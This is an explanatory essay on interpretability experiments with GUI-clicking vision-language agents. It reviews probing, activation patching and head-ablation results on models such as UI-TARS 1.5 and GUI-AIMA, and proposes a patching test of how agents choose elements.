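The difference between the two runs determines what such a test reveals. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions, swaps either the symbol of the correct answer or its content, and each swap tests something different. On a screen, moving the cart icon between runs tests where the model stores the icon's location, while changing the instruction tests what makes the model look for the icon.

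Head ablation removes a head's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average. If the click then misses, the model needed that head, but we don't learn what the head supplied. Removing many heads at once can damage almost any ability, so the experiment needs a comparison run that removes random heads. Both patching and ablation can put a network into states that no real input would produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses.

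### One coloured square

*Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) applied probes, the logit lens and patching to UI-TARS 1.5, a 7B agent that writes its clicks as coordinates. Each image was 476 by 476 pixels, or 17 by 17 patches. One patch was a coloured square and the rest were plain grey. Each instruction had the form "Click on the blue square." Five colours in 289 positions gave 1,445 images.

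| Where the click landed | Clicks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the square | 413 | 28.6% |
| One patch below | 837 | 57.9% |
| Two patches below | 76 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 119 | 8.2% |

The agent therefore missed 71.4% of the squares. (The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as approximately 50%, which doesn't match these counts.)

Under the logit lens, the probability of the digit the model went on to write rose sharply in the last two layers, even when the click was wrong. High confidence in the digits therefore did not rule out this error.

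Neo and colleagues then trained probes at two tokens just before the first digit, the marker that opens the position and the bracket after it. Around layer 14, a probe recovered the square's true position with an average error of less than 10 pixels. The edge of a patch is 14 pixels from its centre, so this is usually accurate enough to hit the square. Probes for the position that the model wrote had an average error of 16 to 20 pixels. In the late layers, another probe predicted whether the click would land one patch too low, with a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

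The patching experiment used one image with a blue square at (154, 154) and another with it at (238, 238). The model should start the first position with a 1 and the second with a 2. Each patch copied the activations at one layer and token from the second image's run into the first's. The measured effect was the change in the difference between the scores of 1 and 2. It was strong at the opening marker in layers 21 to 25, and at the bracket in the last two layers, where the model is about to write the digit anyway.

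Neo and colleagues suggest that the middle layers form an accurate position, which a later step at the opening marker corrupts. They conclude that the model holds both the correct and incorrect locations at the same time.

There is good evidence that the middle layers contain the true position, but weaker evidence for a separate wrong position. Of the 1,326 clicks that landed on the square or one or two patches below it, 837 were one patch below. If each click was at the centre of its patch, always guessing "one patch below" would be right for those 837 and off by 28 pixels for the other 489, an average error of about 10 pixels. Together with the first probe's error of nearly 10 pixels, this could account for the second probe's whole error. The second probe may therefore have recovered the true position and added a typical shift.

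The probe that predicted misses is harder to explain this way, but it could have used the square's position if misses were more common in some rows than in others.

The patching experiment measured the first digit, which belongs to the x-coordinate, but the usual error was in y. Layers 21 to 25 clearly carry information that affects where the model clicks, but the experiment doesn't show that the downward shift arises there. The paper also describes only one pair of images. Patching between a correct click and one that landed one image patch too low, while measuring a digit of y, would test the proposed explanation more directly.

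### A correct map and a wrong click

Neo and colleagues did not draw attention maps, but their results suggest how a map could mark the right place while the click goes elsewhere. If a middle-layer head attended to the square, its map would be correct, but the model could still misplace the click when converting the position into digits. For that map, the location claim would hold but the prediction claim would fail. Showing this directly would require recording the maps on the same images and checking whether they peak on the square when the click lands below it.

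This test had only one element, so none of the errors can be a wrong choice of target. But on a real menu with 28-pixel rows, the same downward shift would select the next item and look like a wrong choice.

Neo and colleagues suggest that the error may occur because the model learned from real interfaces that the place to click is often below the most noticeable feature, as in menus that open downwards. They haven't tested this explanation, and they leave open whether the error also occurs on realistic screens.

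A related experiment changed the patch vectors themselves. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to draw boxes around objects in photographs. When they replaced the vectors of the object's patches with an average image vector, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 5.9%. Replacing the same share of patches at random left it at 35.1%. When they copied some of the object's vectors into the patches around it, the model drew a correspondingly larger box.

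The same method would work for the coloured squares. A researcher could copy the square's vector into a different patch and replace the original with a grey patch's vector. If the click moved as far as the vector did and still landed one patch too low, the model would be taking the location from that vector and adding the error later.

### Whether the image was simply at the wrong scale

Another possible explanation is that the agent's software resized the image or converted the coordinates incorrectly. The counts alone don't rule this out. If every y-coordinate were 10% too large, clicks on squares in the top five rows would still be correct, because the error there would be under 14 pixels. Clicks for the next ten rows would land one patch too low, and those for the bottom two rows would land outside the image. This would give 29% correct clicks and 59% one patch below, almost exactly what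 Neo and colleagues found.

Other details count against a scaling fault. About 92% of the clicks were in the correct column, so the fault would have to stretch the height of a square image but not its width. The clicks also clustered around the centres of patches, whereas a constant stretch would scatter them. The image is 476 pixels on each side, exactly 17 patches of 28 pixels, so it didn't need to be rounded to a whole number of patches.

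Confusion over the coordinate system is also unlikely to be the cause. *CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents on media-editing software, treats the output of UI-TARS 1.5 as positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, while Neo and colleagues treat it as pixels. If their model had used the 0 to 1,000 scale, both coordinates would have been more than double the correct pixel values. For a square at pixel 238, its output would have been 500, which is outside the image.

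The probes can't show whether there is a scaling fault, because they were trained on the true positions and a linear probe would learn to correct any fixed stretch or shift. Such a fault is unlikely, but the published results don't exclude one. Plotting the vertical error row by row would be a good check, because the error from a stretch grows towards the bottom of the image, while the error from a fixed shift stays constant. Repeating the test with images of other sizes would also help.

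Chauhan and Ilyasov at first mistook a software fault for evidence against the design they were testing. In an early version of their experiments, they passed vectors to Qwen2-VL-2B instead of token numbers, and the software silently lost track of which row and column each image patch came from. Accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 39.0% for the unmodified model.

### Which heads GUI-AIMA's map needs

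Intervening on a GUI agent's attention heads is easier when the agent clicks at the peak of their combined attention map, as GUI-AIMA does. Zhou and colleagues took a version of GUI-AIMA trained on 509,000 instructions and kept only the heads with the highest or the lowest weights in the combined map.

| Heads kept | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1% | 53.8% |
| The 30% with the highest weights | 91.0% | 53.5% |
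| The 30% with the lowest weights | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Dropping the lowest-weighted 70% of heads reduced the number of correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro by about five out of 1,581, so the weights are a good guide to which heads mark targets in this model. The highest-weighted heads are mostly in the middle and late layers, such as 22, 28, 33 and 34. This roughly agrees with Ma and colleagues, who found a moderate improvement in an untrained model just from limiting the attention map to layers 16 to 32.

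Even the lowest-weighted heads found 38.1% of the targets, more than twice as many as the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B found by writing coordinates. After training, information about the target's location is evidently spread over many heads. Zhou and colleagues didn't report results for a random 30% of heads, so we can't tell how much of the top group's success depends on which heads it contains and how much on having enough of them.

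The GUI-AIMA paper calls this pruning but doesn't say whether the dropped heads were disabled or only left out of the sum. The second is more likely, because disabling 70% of a model's heads would normally ruin it. In that case, the dropped heads still passed information to later layers, and the experiment identifies only the heads needed to produce the final map, not those an ordinary agent uses to choose an element or even those GUI-AIMA uses to interpret the instruction.

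### Giving a model the wrong action

In the main part of their October 2026 study, Chauhan and Ilyasov changed the action type, which is decided before the click. During training, they told their model whether to click, scroll or type. One version received this as a learned vector added to the text tokens, one as an extra token and one as a word in the prompt. After training, they gave each version the wrong action type, or none, without changing the screenshot or the goal. The table shows how often the output was within 0.1 of the target, where each side of the screen has length 1.

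| Type given to the model | Added vector | Extra token | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.5% | 24.2% | 31.2% |
| Wrong, with "type" in place of "click" | 5.4% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Wrong, with clicks and scrolls swapped | 9.9% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| None | 24.8% | 16.2% | 20.5% |

The second row could be misleading on its own because the training data placed every typing action at the top left corner of the screen, so a model told to type would have learned to choose that corner. Swapping only clicks and scrolls avoids this problem, and accuracy still fell sharply. All three models therefore used the action type to choose a location.

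For the added vector, removing the type lowered the score by less than three points, a difference that could be due to chance, while giving a wrong type lowered it by between 18 and 22. A researcher who had tried only removal might have concluded that the model ignored the signal. The same mistake could happen with attention heads. Setting a head to zero may do little harm because the rest of the network has a reasonable default without it, but replacing the head's output with its output for a different instruction could still change the click.

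A wrong signal can have a strong effect even if the correct signal isn't useful. A model that received no type scored 22.9%. When Chauhan and Ilyasov removed the typing examples from its training data, it scored 29.6%, and no way of supplying the type beat that score by more than 0.2 points.

The wrong type also changed the attention map. In the model with the added vector, the share of image attention close to the target, measured just before the first digit of y, fell from 11.1% to 6.4% with one kind of wrong type and to 4.9% with the other. These figures come from one training run and one layer.

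The action type affected both the attention and the position, but it may not have affected the position through the attention. The model could have selected a different position first, and its attention could have shifted as a result. A researcher could test this by giving the model the wrong action type while restoring the attention weights from the correct run. If the output returned to the target, the attention would be part of the cause. Even that result would leave target choice largely untested, because the action type specifies what to do rather than which element to do it to.

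Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found a similar mismatch between internal changes and behavior in a robot-control model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* tested two such models by altering their instructions. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction such as "left" had some of the largest effects on movement but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. Robot arms aren't GUI agents, but the result is a reason not to judge the importance of an internal change by its size. A GUI agent could click in different places even when its heat maps look nearly the same.

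### Switching off heads that link words to objects

The clearest evidence that a head's attention pattern doesn't always match its effect comes from small models that don't click. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, first released in October 2025, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch to study how words become linked to the things they refer to.

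In the first experiment, every noun had two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech. After text describing a child asking for a new book, the network should assign a higher probability to the spoken word "book" in the next sentence. The measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

They then looked for "aggregate" heads, which carry information from the scene's token to the position just before the spoken word. They identified these heads by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction error. After 20,000 training steps, the 12-layer network had about seven such heads for a typical prompt, mostly in the middle layers. Setting them to zero raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which cuts the word's probability by more than half if surprisal is measured with natural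 logarithms. Zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers gave a surprisal of 4.76.

A second experiment replaced the written scenes with photographs. A head now counted if at least 70% of its flow from the image to the text came from the object's patches.

| Training steps | Heads that met the rule | No heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Selected heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
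| 20,000 | 32 | 9.21 | 9.95 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 9.42 |
| 300,000 | 34 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

By the end of training, removing the selected heads did considerably more damage than removing random ones. At 20,000 steps, about as many heads already drew on the right part of the picture, but removing them did no more damage than removing random heads. A heat map from one of these early heads could have been bright over the correct object even though the head had no special role in the prediction. These heads had passed a selection rule that used gradients as well as attention, which is stricter than choosing heads by their maps alone.

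These networks produced a word for something in the picture, while a GUI agent has to find the place that a word refers to. Wu and colleagues also found heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B but didn't switch them off, and they describe causal tests on full-sized models as an open problem. Park and colleagues have since partly addressed this by blocking heads while models generated bounding boxes around objects in photographs. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on an agent choosing among the elements of a screen.

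### Testing for a choice

Lin and colleagues tested their Re-Prefill method for GUI agents by removing its second pass and only supplying the patch vectors from the first pass again. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by just 0.2 points, so the method's improvement depends on the new computation in the second pass. But that pass recomputes the whole screen, which could help the model locate a target as much as choose one, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

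*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, an attack study, found that redirecting an agent's attention can change which product it selects. This is relevant to how agents choose what to click, but an agent that can be misled through its attention may not rely on attention in the same way without an attack.

Activation patching could test ordinary choices, if the two runs differ in the right ways. Suppose two pages each show a basket of four items, with a "Remove" button beside each one:

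| Row | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chair, $80 | Chair, $80 |
| 2 | Table, $40 | Lamp, $40 |
| 3 | Mirror, $60 | Table, $20 |
| 4 | Lamp, $20 | Mirror, $60 |

On page A, the instruction is to remove the cheapest item, so the agent should click the button for the lamp in row 4. On page B, it is to remove the dearest, so the agent should click the one for the chair in row 1. The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second and sees where the agent clicks on page B:

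| What the copied activation carries | Click on page B |
|---|---|
| The rule, "cheapest" | Row 3, the table |
| The chosen item, the lamp | Row 2, the lamp |
| The chosen place, row 4 | Row 4, the mirror |
| Nothing that affects the click | Row 1, the chair |

Each possibility leads to a different button. If activations from early layers and tokens carried the rule and later ones carried the lamp, the model would have made its choice somewhere in between. The researcher could then change the attention of individual heads in that range and compare the effects with those of changing random heads in the same layers. If changing a head switched the click from one item to another, that head would be a good candidate for contributing to the choice. If a head had an effect only after the activations already carried the lamp, its attention map would show how the agent finds the button.

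The experiment would need many pages, with the items and prices in different orders. If the agent writes a thought before clicking, the researcher would also have to patch the model before the thought names the lamp.
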